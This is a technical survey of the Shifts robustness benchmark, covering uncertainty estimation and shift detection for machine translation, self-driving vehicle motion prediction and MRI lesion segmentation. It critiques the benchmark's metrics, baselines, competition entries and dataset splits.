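Vazhentsev and colleagues conclude that density methods are more effective than ensembles, and their English–German results support this. But for the language pair in Shifts, the ordinary probability of a single model did better than the Mahalanobis distance and about as well as the ensemble. The ensemble took more than 11 times as long to run as a single model, so it is hard to justify for detecting Reddit comments. Unlike in the weather task, mutual information did worse than total uncertainty.

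The probabilities were very unreliable on other kinds of text. When the English–German system was given French, it often copied the sentence unchanged and assigned the copy a high probability. In this case, every score based on a single model's probabilities had a ROC-AUC below 40%, worse than chance, while the Mahalanobis distance reached 92%.

The system also made confident mistakes on Reddit comments. One comment compared some people to "a boss fight", a term from video games. The Russian translation called them the boss of the fight, and the system's uncertainty was only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

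The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the training sentences form a single cluster, but *Rainproof* (2022) shows that a translation model's encoder vectors can form several. This may explain the distance's poorer result on English–Russian. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) subtracts the distance to a second distribution, fitted to general web text, so that the score reflects what is specific to the training data. *AP-OOD* (2026) combines the vectors with attention instead of averaging them.

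In English–German tests, Fathullah and colleagues found that the ensemble's uncertainty fell as the output got longer, because the networks became more confident towards the end of a sentence. The Reddit comments in Shifts are about a third shorter than the news sentences, so if the baseline behaves the same way, its ROC-AUC of 80% for detecting Reddit comments is partly due to their length. The group's English–Russian ensemble supports this suspicion. Using total uncertainty, it distinguished Reddit comments from news with a ROC-AUC of 71%, but scored 39% on medical summaries, which tend to have longer sentences.

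They then trained a single network to imitate the spread of an ensemble's outputs. In the English–German tests, its uncertainty hardly depended on length. For English–Russian, it reached 73% on Reddit and 51% on the medical text using total uncertainty, and 63% on the medical text using knowledge uncertainty. It translated about as well as the five-model ensemble and took less than half as long to train. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) also aims to make uncertainty scores independent of length, but for large language models.

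Both studies of the WMT 2020 models measured only translation quality and how well uncertainty scores detected shifted text. Neither tested whether the scores can be used to find bad translations, which is the main question in Shifts. Vazhentsev and colleagues left selective prediction to future work.

### Large language models and informal text

Translation has since moved from purpose-built systems to general language models, which also have more trouble with informal text. *Redefining Machine Translation on Social Network Services with Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a test of 2,858 English–Chinese cases from social networks, on the grounds that language models had improved formal translation more than translation of posts full of slang and cultural references. According to the paper, human translations of such posts are scarce and often poor, so there is little good training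 data.

*Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) compared translations of humorous posts with translations of short, emotional snippets. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 79.5 out of 100 on the posts and 71.6 on the snippets. GPT-5 did particularly well on the snippets. Google Translate usually kept the meaning of slang but lost the informal tone. Older encoder–decoder systems, which have the same broad design as the Shifts baseline, did poorly. *CULTURE-CMT* (2026) is a newer benchmark for translating social media posts in context.

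The two studies with results concern Chinese, and their findings may not carry over to Russian. They do suggest that a current language model would beat the 2021 baseline on Reddit comments by a wide margin, but such a score would be hard to interpret as a measure of robustness. Reddit counts as shifted in this task because the WMT training data contain little like it. A current model's training data, drawn from a large part of the web, probably include a lot of Reddit text, and possibly the test sentences and their Russian references, which have been public since the end of 2021.

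### Can GLEU still be trusted?

Research in this area has largely replaced word overlap with learned metrics, which are neural networks trained to predict human ratings of translations. These metrics can treat "exhausted" and "very tired" as nearly the same in meaning. The 2026 study of Chinese social media used the learned metric XCOMET, together with GEMBA, in which a language model rates the translation. *COMET-poly* (2025) extends the approach by taking other candidate translations into account when scoring one.

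GLEU can still be used to compare similar systems over thousands of sentences, because its quirks affect them about equally. It is less suited to evaluating uncertainty scores, because a retention curve depends on which individual sentences have the largest errors, and GLEU is least reliable at identifying those. A model that is rightly confident in a good paraphrase gets a large error and a low uncertainty, which counts against its uncertainty estimate. Some of the baseline's weak ordering may therefore be due to GLEU.

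Libovický (2021) noted in *Machine Translation Weekly 94* that the best learned metrics all seemed to rest on the same language model and had trouble with sentences from unfamiliar domains. A metric trained on ratings of news translations could therefore misjudge translations of the Reddit comments in Shifts.

Human ratings would avoid this problem. In the 2019 robustness track, professional translators saw the reference and the system's output side by side, in random order, and rated each from 1 to 100. A few hundred such ratings for the Shifts baseline would show how well GLEU and the learned metrics identify its bad translations.

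## Vehicle motion prediction in new cities and bad weather

The third task in the 2021 dataset is to predict where the vehicles around a self-driving car will go over the next five seconds. The car needs this forecast because it can't change speed instantly, and sudden braking is uncomfortable or dangerous for its passengers. As in translation, there can be several right answers, but errors are easier to measure because they are distances in metres.

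### What the scenes contain

Yandex's self-driving fleet recorded 600,000 ten-second scenes in Moscow, Skolkovo and Innopolis in Russia, Tel Aviv and Modiin in Israel, and Ann Arbor in the United States. The scenes total 1,667 hours, more than any earlier public dataset of this kind. A model receives the first five seconds of a scene and predicts vehicle positions over the last five, at five positions per second.

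Each scene is a moving map showing the position, velocity, acceleration and heading of every vehicle, the position and velocity of every pedestrian, and the lanes, speed limits, crosswalks and traffic lights. Yandex's software worked out the movements from lidar, radar and cameras. The dataset contains no camera images, so a model can infer rain or snow only from the way people drive.

Scoring covers only vehicles that the sensors tracked for the full five seconds, so a car that disappeared behind a bus isn't scored. Yandex also removed scenes in which the car's systems had a fault or objects moved in impossible ways. If heavy snow causes more of these faults, this filtering removed some of the scenes with the hardest weather.

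| Part | Places | Weather | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Moscow | Dry | 388,406 |
| In-domain development | Moscow | Dry | 27,036 |
| In-domain evaluation | Moscow | Dry | 26,865 |
| Shifted development | Skolkovo, Innopolis, Modiin | Dry, rain or snow | 9,569 |
| Shifted evaluation | Ann Arbor, Tel Aviv | Dry, rain, sleet or snow | 9,939 |

The canonical partition leaves out the remaining 138,000 or so scenes, such as those of Moscow in the rain.

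The shift is mostly a change of city, and weather plays a small part. Two-thirds of the shifted evaluation scenes come from Ann Arbor. The published counts imply that at most 2,057 of the 9,939 shifted scenes, or 21%, have any rain, sleet or snow. This upper limit is the total number of wet evaluation scenes minus those from Moscow. Malinin and colleagues don't score wet and dry scenes separately, so we can't tell from their results how much bad weather worsens a model's predictions.

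Yandex selected the scenes from a much larger collection made over eight months, favouring scenes in which its own motion predictor had made mistakes and places where the fleet drove less often. Average errors on Shifts are therefore probably higher than on an ordinary drive. The selection also affects comparisons between models, because a model with the same weaknesses as Yandex's predictor will score worse than an equally good model with different weaknesses.

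Many of the vehicles are easy to predict because they are standing still. In the training split, the tag for standing still appears eight times as often as the tags for moving left and right combined.

### What a model must output

For each vehicle, a model returns up to five trajectories with confidences that sum to one. Each confidence is the trajectory's likelihood relative to the others, for example 70% for a right turn and 30% for a left. The model also returns one uncertainty score for the vehicle as a whole, which the self-driving car's planner can use to decide whether to rely on any of the trajectories.

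The basic error is the average displacement error (ADE), the distance between the predicted position $s_t$ and the true position $s_t^*$, averaged over the $T = 25$ steps:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s_t - s_t^*\rVert$$

The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. Since a model returns several trajectories, the benchmark has to combine their errors. minADE and minFDE use only the trajectory with the lowest error, while weightedADE averages the ADEs of all the trajectories, weighted by confidence. If a model gives 80% confidence to a path that is 1 metre off and 20% to one that is 6 metres off, its minADE is 1 metre and its weightedADE is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 metres. Because minADE ignores the confidences, a model can do well on it by spreading out its guesses, even if its confidences are poor.

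Malinin and colleagues introduced another metric for this task, the corrected negative log-likelihood (cNLL), and the competition ranked entries by the R-AUC calculated from it. It treats each predicted path as the centre of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one metre, and measures how probable the true path is under the mixture of all five. Write $c^{(d)}$ for the confidence of path $d$. Then

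$$\text{cNLL} = -\ln\sum_{d} c^{(d)}\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s_t^{(d)}-s_t^*\rVert^2\right)$$

The correction removes a constant, so that a perfect, fully confident forecast scores zero. A single path that is 1 metre off at every step scores 12.5, while errors of 2 and 4 metres score 50 and 200. A prediction is considered acceptable if its cNLL is below 25. Malinin and colleagues describe this threshold as a deviation of about 1 metre, but by the formula it corresponds to a constant error of 1.4 metres, or 1 metre along each axis of the map.

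### Why weightedADE can reward a path between two roads

Malinin and colleagues added cNLL because weightedADE can favour a forecast that no driver would follow. Their example is a number equally likely to fall near 10 or near −10, with a standard deviation of 1 around each. This is like a T-junction where half the cars turn right and half turn left. One model predicts both turns with 50% confidence each, and another predicts only the midpoint, 0, which would take the car into the wall opposite.

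The Shifts paper gives weightedADE values of 201.5 for the two turns and 101.5 for the midpoint. These are close to the average squared errors, 201 and 101, but weightedADE is supposed to measure distance. The table gives the correct values and adds a junction where 70% of the cars turn right.

| True outcomes | Forecast | weightedADE | cNLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% near 10, 50% near −10 | Both turns, 50% each | 10.4 | 1.19 |
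| 50% near 10, 50% near −10 | Midpoint | 10.0 | 50.5 |
| 70% near 10, 30% near −10 | Both turns, 70% and 30% | 8.9 | 1.11 |
| 70% near 10, 30% near −10 | Midpoint | 10.0 | 50.5 |
| 70% near 10, 30% near −10 | Right turn only | 6.6 | 60.5 |

When the turns are equally likely, the midpoint does score better on weightedADE, but by 0.4, far less than the printed figures suggest. The argument still holds, because a metric is misleading if it scores a path into the wall even slightly better than a correct forecast. When one turn is more common, the midpoint scores worse, and weightedADE instead rewards a model for leaving out the rarer turn. That may be the more dangerous flaw in practice, since few junctions split traffic exactly in half.

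The fault arises because weightedADE is a sum with a separate term for each predicted path. Every term is smallest for the same path, the one with the lowest average distance to all the outcomes, so a model scores best by making all its paths identical to that one. In cNLL the sum is inside the logarithm, so one path close to the truth is enough for a good score unless its confidence is tiny.

cNLL has also been criticised. In *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) object that it fixes the spread around every path at one metre. A model's score therefore doesn't improve if it gives a car's position in 0.2 seconds with far more certainty than its position in five seconds.

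Squaring the distances also lets a minority of vehicles dominate the average. The best baseline has an average cNLL of 65, although about four-fifths of its predictions are acceptable. The rest must average at least 200, which is the score of a path that is 4 metres off throughout. Because the errors are so uneven, ranking predictions well by uncertainty can greatly lower R-AUC.

### Robust Imitative Planning

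The baselines use Robust Imitative Planning (RIP), which Malinin and colleagues adapted from earlier research on how a self-driving car can plan its own route. It works with an ensemble of networks, each able to generate trajectories and to calculate how probable any given trajectory is. With five networks, it goes through these steps:

1. Each network generates ten trajectories for the vehicle, which makes 50.
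2. Every network calculates the log-probability of all 50, including those from the other networks. This gives 250 numbers.
3. RIP averages the five log-probabilities of each trajectory to give it one score. A more cautious variant subtracts their standard deviation from the average, so that a path about which the networks disagree drops in the ranking.
4. It keeps the five trajectories with the highest scores.
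5. It averages those five scores and reverses the sign. The result is the uncertainty score.
6. It turns the five scores into confidences that sum to one, using the softmax function.

A path has to look plausible to the whole ensemble to survive step 4, so one network's wild guess usually drops out.

Malinin and colleagues tried two kinds of network in this scheme. Behavioural cloning uses a recurrent network that predicts the path one position at a time, with a normal distribution over each next position. The deep imitative model uses a flow, a series of reversible steps that turn random noise into a trajectory. Training increases the probability that each network assigns to the paths of real drivers.

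They also read the same input, an overhead picture of the scene with 128 × 128 pixels, each covering one square metre. It shows the map and the state of all moving objects at the last observed moment. The dataset includes the earlier positions, but the prepared pictures don't show them.

The table gives evaluation results, with distances in metres. As in the weather task, one row gives R-AUC as a share of the R-AUC of a random ordering.

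| Score | Cloning, single | Cloning, five | Flow, single | Flow, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cNLL, in-domain | 60.2 | 57.8 | 50.5 | 51.2 |
| cNLL, shifted | 98.8 | 95.0 | 76.0 | 78.9 |
| cNLL, all | 67.9 | 65.2 | 55.6 | 56.7 |
| weightedADE, all | 1.16 | 1.08 | 1.62 | 1.49 |
| minADE, all | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| R-AUC (cNLL) | 12.91 | 10.57 | 14.32 | 15.16 |
| R-AUC as a share of random ordering | 38% | 32% | 52% | 53% |
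| ROC-AUC | 52.8% | 52.1% | 51.8% | 50.9% |

The flow ensemble has a better cNLL than behavioural cloning (56.7 against 65.2) but a much worse R-AUC (15.16 against 10.57), so behavioural cloning's uncertainty scores must be far better at identifying its large errors.

A possible reason is that the flow model varies its guesses too much. Malinin and colleagues suggest that it covers ambiguous scenes well but predicts overly complex paths in obvious ones, which would explain its good minADE and poor weightedADE. If it spreads its guesses even for a car going straight ahead, all its trajectories get a middling probability, and an uncertainty score built from those probabilities would differ little between vehicles that are easy to predict and those that are hard.

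Ensembling lowers the R-AUC of behavioural cloning by 18% but does not improve the flow model's. Cloning's cNLL is better with three networks (62.9) than with one (67.9) or five (65.2). Five networks produce 50 candidate paths instead of 30, so the five top-scoring paths may more often be near-copies of the most common manoeuvre and miss a rarer turn.

Malinin and colleagues also tested networks with dropout left on while generating trajectories, and some of these beat the official baseline. A single behavioural cloning network with dropout has an R-AUC of 10.22, better than the ensemble of five ordinary networks. An ensemble of three networks with dropout, using the cautious variant of step 3, reaches 9.39. Anyone comparing a new ensemble method with RIP should use these figures as well as the competition's 10.57.

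### Why the scores find errors but not new cities

On the evaluation data, every version of RIP has a ROC-AUC between 50% and 55%, so its uncertainty scores barely distinguish scenes in Moscow from scenes in Ann Arbor. The scores are still about as useful for detecting errors in the new cities as in Moscow. For the behavioural cloning ensemble, R-AUC is 32% of the random value on in-domain data and 35% on shifted data.

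Malinin and colleagues suggest that data uncertainty is high everywhere, for example when a car approaches a junction, and may outweigh any uncertainty that comes from unfamiliar streets. Many vehicles in the new cities, such as parked cars, are also easy to predict and rightly get the same low uncertainty scores as in Moscow.

RIP also discards disagreement within the ensemble, the signal that worked best for this purpose in the weather task. Step 3 averages the networks' log-probabilities, and two networks that disagree can have the same average as two that agree. The cautious variant does use the spread of the log-probabilities. This raised ROC-AUC from 53.2% to 54.5% for five networks with dropout, but lowered it from 52.1% to 51.4% for five without. Nobody seems to have tested the spread on its own.

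Part of the shift may be impossible to detect from these inputs. If drivers in light rain behave much as they do on a dry road, the inputs contain no information about the rain.

### The 2021 entries

The first two places went to single networks, and only the third-placed team used an ensemble.

| Team | Ensemble | R-AUC (cNLL) | Share of random ordering | cNLL | weightedADE | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
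| SBTeam | No | 2.57 | 33% | 15.7 | 1.85 | 0.53 |
| Alexey and Dmitry | No | 2.62 | 34% | 15.6 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| NTU_CMLab_Mira | Yes | 8.64 | 28% | 61.9 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| Baseline (cloning, five networks) | Yes | 10.57 | 32% | 65.1 | 1.08 | 0.82 |

The two leading entries cut R-AUC to a quarter of the baseline's, and nearly all of the reduction came from better trajectories. Their uncertainty scores improved on random ordering no more than RIP's did.

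Training probably explains most of the difference between the baselines and the two leading teams' models. According to Wiederer and colleagues, each baseline network samples its paths from a distribution with a single peak, which works poorly at a T-junction. Both leading teams trained a network to output several paths and their confidences at once, as a mixture with the same one-metre spread that cNLL assumes. They therefore optimised almost exactly what the competition measured, and each path could specialise in a different manoeuvre.

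*Transformer based trajectory prediction* (Postnikov, Gamayunov and Ferrer, 2021) describes the winning entry, from the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology and a robotics laboratory at Sberbank, a Russian bank. A vision transformer splits an image of the scene into patches and relates them to each other with attention, and a small network turns the result into trajectories.

SBTeam estimated uncertainty with error regression, in which an extra output learns to predict the size of the model's error. The entry's weightedADE of 1.85 was by far the worst of the four, and it would have placed below the baseline if the competition had been ranked by that metric.

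The runner-up entry, *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset* (Pustynnikov and Eremeev, 2021), represents lanes, crosswalks and past movements as chains of short line segments instead of a picture. The chains cover a square of 120 metres around the vehicle and, unlike the prepared pictures, include the full five seconds of past movement. The network, based on an earlier design called VectorNet, summarises each chain as a vector and combines information across the vectors using attention. A transformer decoder then produces the paths. Pustynnikov and Eremeev trained the network on half of the data with a single graphics card.

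Without the transformer decoder, the network reached an R-AUC of 2.94, which would still have been far ahead of third place. Adding the decoder lowered it to 2.62.

Their uncertainty score comes from a spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP), which estimates how far an input lies from the training data in one pass through the network. Spectral normalisation restricts how much a layer can distort distances, so that different scenes stay apart inside the network. The last layer then calculates a variance from a list of features $\Phi$ describing the scene:

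$$U = \Phi^{\top}\hat{\Sigma}\,\Phi$$

The matrix $\hat{\Sigma}$ shrinks in every direction that the training scenes cover. For a single feature with the team's starting value of 0.1, ignoring the phasing out of older batches, the variance is 1/0.1 = 10 with no training examples and 1/100.1, or about 0.01, after a hundred examples of strength 1. A scene with unusual features should therefore get a high score.

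Pustynnikov and Eremeev plotted this score against cNLL on the development data and found that the two rise together. They also concluded that the model could detect unfamiliar examples, but the leaderboard results do not support this. The model's ROC-AUC was 54.0%, and SBTeam's was 53.1%.

*3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge* (Tseng, Lin and colleagues, 2021) stayed closest to the baseline. It kept behavioural cloning and RIP but replaced the image network with NFNet, added an attention layer, and included the average and final displacement in the training loss. For RIP, it used the most pessimistic network's score for each path instead of the average.

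In their tests on the development data, the new image network lowered the average displacement on Moscow scenes from 1.63 to 1.23 metres, attention lowered it to 1.17, and the new loss lowered it to 1.14. On the shifted scenes, the new image network lowered it from 1.52 to 1.30 metres, attention raised it slightly to 1.33, and the new loss lowered it to 1.23.

The entry had the best weightedADE of the four, but its cNLL was only slightly better than the baseline's. Adding distance to the loss pulls a network towards one safe path, which improves weightedADE but not cNLL. The entry also had the best ordering in the table, at 28% of the random value, so the ensemble and its pessimistic scoring may have helped with uncertainty. But its rivals had a quarter of its average error, and better ordering could not make up that difference.

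Yandex Research gave an honourable mention to Home, a team of Thomas Gilles and four colleagues. In a later paper, *Uncertainty estimation for Cross-dataset performance in Trajectory prediction* (2022), Gilles, Sabatini and colleagues tested two leading models across Shifts and three other driving datasets, Argoverse, nuScenes and Interaction, to see which dataset best prepares a model for the others. They also proposed an uncertainty estimate and used it to improve performance across datasets. According to Wiederer and colleagues, the estimate adds up the values in a heatmap predicted by a single model, so it too avoids the extra computation of an ensemble.

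### One score for errors, another for new cities

The 2021 entries differ in both their predicted trajectories and their uncertainty scores, so the leaderboard can't show which of these scores is best. Wiederer and colleagues compared several scores more directly by applying them to the same network. They adapted HiVT, a transformer for traffic scenes, to predict five trajectories and the spread around each.

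The table uses weightedADE as the error. For this network, random ordering gives an R-AUC of 0.536 and perfect ordering gives 0.190. The prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for random ordering and 1 for perfect ordering, can be calculated from these values and the network's own R-AUC.

| Uncertainty score | R-AUC (weightedADE) | Rejection ratio | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error regression (as in SBTeam's entry) | 0.232 | 0.88 | 52.3% |
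| Likelihood under the predicted mixture | 0.244 | 0.84 | 50.3% |
| SNGP (as in the second-placed entry) | 0.265 | 0.78 | 52.6% |
| Average confidence of the paths (as in RIP) | 0.440 | 0.28 | 54.6% |
| Density of the network's internal features | 0.440 | 0.28 | 56.8% |

Error regression comes very close to the ideal ordering. It learns from errors on ordinary training scenes, so it needs no ensemble or shifted examples. The averaging used in RIP does poorly here, but this version had only one network to average over, so the result is weak evidence about how RIP performs with five.

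The last row is a detector that Wiederer and colleagues designed only to detect shift. After training the network, they fitted a mixture of six normal distributions to its internal representations of the Moscow scenes. A vehicle gets a high score if its representation falls where the mixture has low density. This detector is the best of the five at detecting new cities and tied for the worst at finding errors. They concluded that one score cannot do both, so their system uses a separate score for each. Together, the two scores add 5% to the running time, while an ensemble of five would add 400%.

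Shift detection improves slightly, but 56.8% is still close to chance. Choosing six components also required the development set's shift labels, which Shifts provides for analysis.

A version trained with the spread fixed at one metre, for comparison with the competition, had a cNLL of 12.0 and an R-AUC of 2.21, against SBTeam's R-AUC of 2.57. The better network also degraded less in the new cities. Its cNLL rose by 31% from in-domain to shifted data, compared with 64% for the behavioural cloning ensemble.

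### Detecting a new city from the recent past

*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) made a larger advance in detecting shift, with a ROC-AUC of 71% on the Shifts evaluation data, compared with 56.8% for the density method.

De Vita and colleagues started from the observation that a network's training loss tends to produce unusual gradients on unfamiliar inputs. The gradient measures how strongly, and in which direction, the network would have to change to fit the example. Calculating it requires the right answer, but on the road the other vehicles' future paths aren't known yet. They therefore trained an additional decoder on a task with a known answer, predicting the second half of the five observed seconds from the first, and left the original network unchanged. At test time they calculated the loss on the second half and used the size of its gradient at the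 decoder's last layer as the uncertainty score.

The comparisons suggest that every part of this method matters. The loss distinguishes new cities from Moscow about as well as chance, with a ROC-AUC of 51%. Using gradients with respect to all the decoder's parameters raises this to 59%, and using only the gradients at the last layer raises it to 71%. Networks that reconstruct the observed path instead of forecasting its second half stay below 58% with all of these scores.

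Surprisingly, the gradient contains information that the loss lacks, and the reason may affect how far to trust the gradient as a score. For a normal distribution, the gradient with respect to the predicted mean is the error divided by the variance. An error of 0.1 metres with a predicted standard deviation of 0.1 gives a gradient of 10, while an error of 1 metre with a standard deviation of 1 gives a gradient of 1, although the loss is higher in the second case. The score is therefore very sensitive to small errors in confident forecasts. Such errors could come from unfamiliar driving, but also from slight differences in how Yandex's tracking software measured positions in each city. De Vita and colleagues did not try to separate these two causes.

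In a test on Argoverse, left turns, right turns or fast vehicles were removed from the training data and then detected with ROC-AUCs of 70% to 79%. But the removed cases often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of the result on Shifts. This was attributed to unstable training. If the direction can reverse, an engineer who has no shifted examples cannot know whether a high or a low score indicates a shift.

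The method did better in a driving simulator, where it recognised collisions one second ahead. At intersections its ROC-AUC was 96%, compared with 68% for the best alternative, and it took 3 to 4 milliseconds per step. De Vita and colleagues did not report R-AUC on Shifts, so it is unknown whether the score also identifies bad forecasts, and the results of Wiederer and colleagues give reason to doubt it.

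### Moving between driving datasets

Most motion prediction studies still train and test models on one dataset, as *UniTraj* (2024) points out. *UniTraj* converts nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset to a common format so that researchers can train a model on one and test it on another.

Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, trained three models on one dataset and tested them on another. When they trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo, the smallest model, which also had the most assumptions about movement built into its design, did best. In the opposite direction, all three models transferred poorly, although the same one still did best. Built-in assumptions thus seem to help a model in unfamiliar conditions, and the choice of training data matters at least as much.

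Manas and Schlauch (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, take their assumptions from written driving rules, such as the duty to stop. A language model turns the rules into labels for the training scenes, and the network trains on these labels before it trains on what drivers did. The method is called SHIFT but is unrelated to the Shifts dataset. Its uncertainty estimate extends the SNGP approach that Pustynnikov and Eremeev used on Shifts. Manas and Schlauch tested it on nuScenes, including with little training data and in locations new to the model.

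The poor transfer from Waymo to Argoverse 2 suggests that results can depend on the direction of the test. The canonical partition of Shifts tests only transfer from Moscow to other places, but the dataset would allow other directions. For example, a researcher could train on its Ann Arbor data, about 34,000 scenes, and test in Moscow, although the training set would be less than a tenth the size of the official one.

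## Multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation in new hospitals

A model in the lesion task trains on 33 brain scans, compared with almost 400,000 driving scenes in the motion task, and then has to work on scans from sites that contributed no training data. Malinin and colleagues point out that with so few examples, even a new scan from one of the training sites usually differs somewhat from the training data.

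### Marking lesions in a brain scan

Multiple sclerosis is an incurable disease in which the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord. About 2.8 million people had it in 2020. Inflammation leaves lesions in the brain's white matter, the tissue that carries signals between regions. Doctors use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to track the number and size of a patient's lesions and to check for new ones. Marking lesions by hand takes a long time.

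An MRI scan is a three-dimensional grid of small blocks called voxels. A model estimates the probability that each voxel belongs to a lesion. The voxels with probabilities above a threshold form the model's mask, which the benchmark compares with the mask that experts drew.

The dataset has a FLAIR scan, in which lesions look bright, and a T1-weighted scan of each brain. The organisers used the T1 scan to locate the brain and cut away the skull. They also reduced noise, evened out the brightness and resampled everything to voxels of one cubic millimetre, so 1,000 lesion voxels make one millilitre.

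### Six sites with different scanners, annotators and patients

The table lists the sites of the 172 scans. Magnet strength is in tesla (T).

| Site | Scanner | Original voxel size (mm) | Annotators | Training | Development | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rennes | Siemens, 3 T | 0.50 × 0.50 × 1.10 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Bordeaux | GE, 3 T | 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.90 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Lyon | Siemens, 1.5 T, and Philips, 3 T | 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.25 and 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.70 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 17 |
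| Best | Philips, 3 T | 0.82 × 0.82 × 2.20 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Ljubljana | Siemens, 3 T | 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.80 | 3 | – | 25 (shifted) | – |
| Lausanne | Siemens, 3 T | 1.00 × 1.00 × 1.20 | 2 | – | – | 74 (shifted) |

Resampling gives all voxels the same size but can't restore lost detail. A small lesion may fall within a single slice of a scan from Best, where slices are 2.2 mm thick.

The expert masks also differ by source. The French and Ljubljana masks are a consensus of several annotators, while Best and Lausanne supply a single mask for each scan.

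The patients may differ even more. The average lesion volume is 10.0 millilitres in the in-domain evaluation scans, 17.1 in the shifted development set from Ljubljana and 3.3 in the shifted evaluation set from Lausanne. A team that adjusted its model to Ljubljana's lesion volumes could therefore have made it worse for Lausanne. All the Lausanne patients have the relapsing-remitting form of the disease, in which attacks alternate with recovery, while the other parts of the dataset include progressive forms. The scanner changes less between Ljubljana and Lausanne, because both used the same Siemens model.

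### Overlap with older datasets

All 98 public scans come from older datasets. The French scans are from MSSEG-1, the dataset from a 2016 competition with 13 teams, according to FLI-IAM's *MS segmentation challenge using a data management and processing infrastructure*. The Best scans are from a competition at the 2015 ISBI imaging conference, and the Ljubljana scans are from a public collection called PubMRI. A network pretrained on the full MSSEG-1 or ISBI data may already have used Shifts evaluation scans in training, so researchers who start from a pretrained network should check for this.

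The overlap also shows that the dataset has fewer patients than scans. *Longitudinal multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* describes the 2015 competition, whose training data had five patients with an average of 4.4 scans each, or about 22 scans. Shifts has 21 scans from Best, so they probably come from the same five people. The nine Best scans in the evaluation set would then come from about two patients.

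Malinin and colleagues write that all scans of one patient are in the same part of the split. The development set has two scans from Best, so this is possible only if one of the patients there had just two scans in the dataset. Otherwise the development set, which they used to decide when to stop training and where to set the threshold, shares a patient with the training set.

Best may not be a hospital site. Philips has its medical division in this Dutch town, and Malinin and colleagues give the scanner model there only as "Philips Medical", so someone may have mistaken the manufacturer's address for the location of the scans.

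### Why the Lausanne scans stay hidden

The Lausanne patients can withdraw their data at any time, and the hospital can honour a withdrawal only if it controls every copy. The organisers therefore could not release the scans, even to researchers who sign an agreement, so outsiders cannot examine the cases on which their models fail.

### How the authors chose the shifted sites

Malinin and colleagues trained an ensemble of five networks on data from all the public sites except one, tested it on the remaining site, and repeated this for each of the five sites. The scores are in normalized Dice (derived below), which measures how well the model's mask matches the experts' mask. A perfect match scores 100.

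| Site left out | Score on familiar sites | Score on the site left out | Score on Lausanne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rennes | 68.0 | 72.5 | 66.5 |
| Bordeaux | 66.3 | 72.7 | 63.3 |
| Lyon | 65.2 | 70.7 | 64.5 |
| Best | 66.7 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| Ljubljana | 68.9 | 50.9 | 57.5 |

Ljubljana had the largest drop, 18 points, so it became the shifted development set. The models scored 4 to 6 points higher at Rennes, Bordeaux and Lyon than at the familiar sites.

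This doesn't mean that a model can move to a new hospital without performing worse. The three French sites belong to one dataset with seven annotators per scan, and the tests that left one site out kept the other two in the training data. But the French scanners came from three manufacturers and had two magnet strengths, and these differences didn't visibly reduce performance. Ljubljana and Best each come from a different dataset. Their different annotators and patients seem to matter more than the scanner, although the evidence is limited, with only 8 to 29 scans per site.

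Because the official split was chosen for having the largest drop in performance, it also tests a hard case rather than a typical one. Molchanova, Raina and colleagues (2023), in *Structural-Based Uncertainty in Deep Learning Across Anatomical Scales*, ran the baseline ensemble on another 162 patients, from Basel. It scored 62.8 there, compared with 68.9 on in-domain scans and 53.3 on Ljubljana and Lausanne together. A developer who took the official split as typical would expect a drop more than twice as large as the one in Basel.

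The Ljubljana scans are also hard to segment in themselves. An ensemble trained only on them scored 57.0 at Ljubljana and between 62 and 70 at every other site. Most of the 18-point drop may therefore come from the scans' difficulty rather than their unfamiliarity.

The canonical split also makes Lausanne harder, as the last column of the table shows. Ensembles scored 62 to 66 at Lausanne when their training data included Ljubljana, and 57.5 when it didn't. Even the ensemble trained on Ljubljana alone scored 62.1. The split therefore keeps the most useful public scans for Lausanne out of the training set. This is legitimate in a test of robustness, but a team that adds the Ljubljana scans to its training data can't fairly compare its result with the baselines.

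### How much of the loss comes from the threshold

Some of the error at a new site comes from the threshold that turns probabilities into a mask. Malinin and colleagues tested this with models trained on one site each. The Rennes model scored 40.6 at Lausanne with a threshold tuned at Rennes, and 54.3 with the best threshold for Lausanne. The Lyon model improved from 52.0 to 60.1, and the Bordeaux model did not improve.

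These gains are upper limits, because choosing the ideal threshold requires knowing the right answers. A hospital could still set a better threshold using a few of its own labeled scans, which takes far less work than training a new model. The benchmark doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that a model receives no information about the new site.

### From Dice to normalized Dice

The usual score for segmentation is the Dice coefficient. Let TP be the number of lesion voxels that the model marks correctly, FP the number of healthy voxels that it marks by mistake, and FN the number of lesion voxels that it misses. Then

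$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

The Dice score equals the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It tends to be higher for patients with more lesion tissue, even if the model is equally good at finding lesions in all patients.

If the threshold is so low that the model marks every voxel as lesion, recall is 100% and precision equals the lesion load, the share of all voxels that belong to lesions. Precision is then 1% for a patient with a load of 1% and 0.01% for a patient with a load of 0.01%, whichever model is used.

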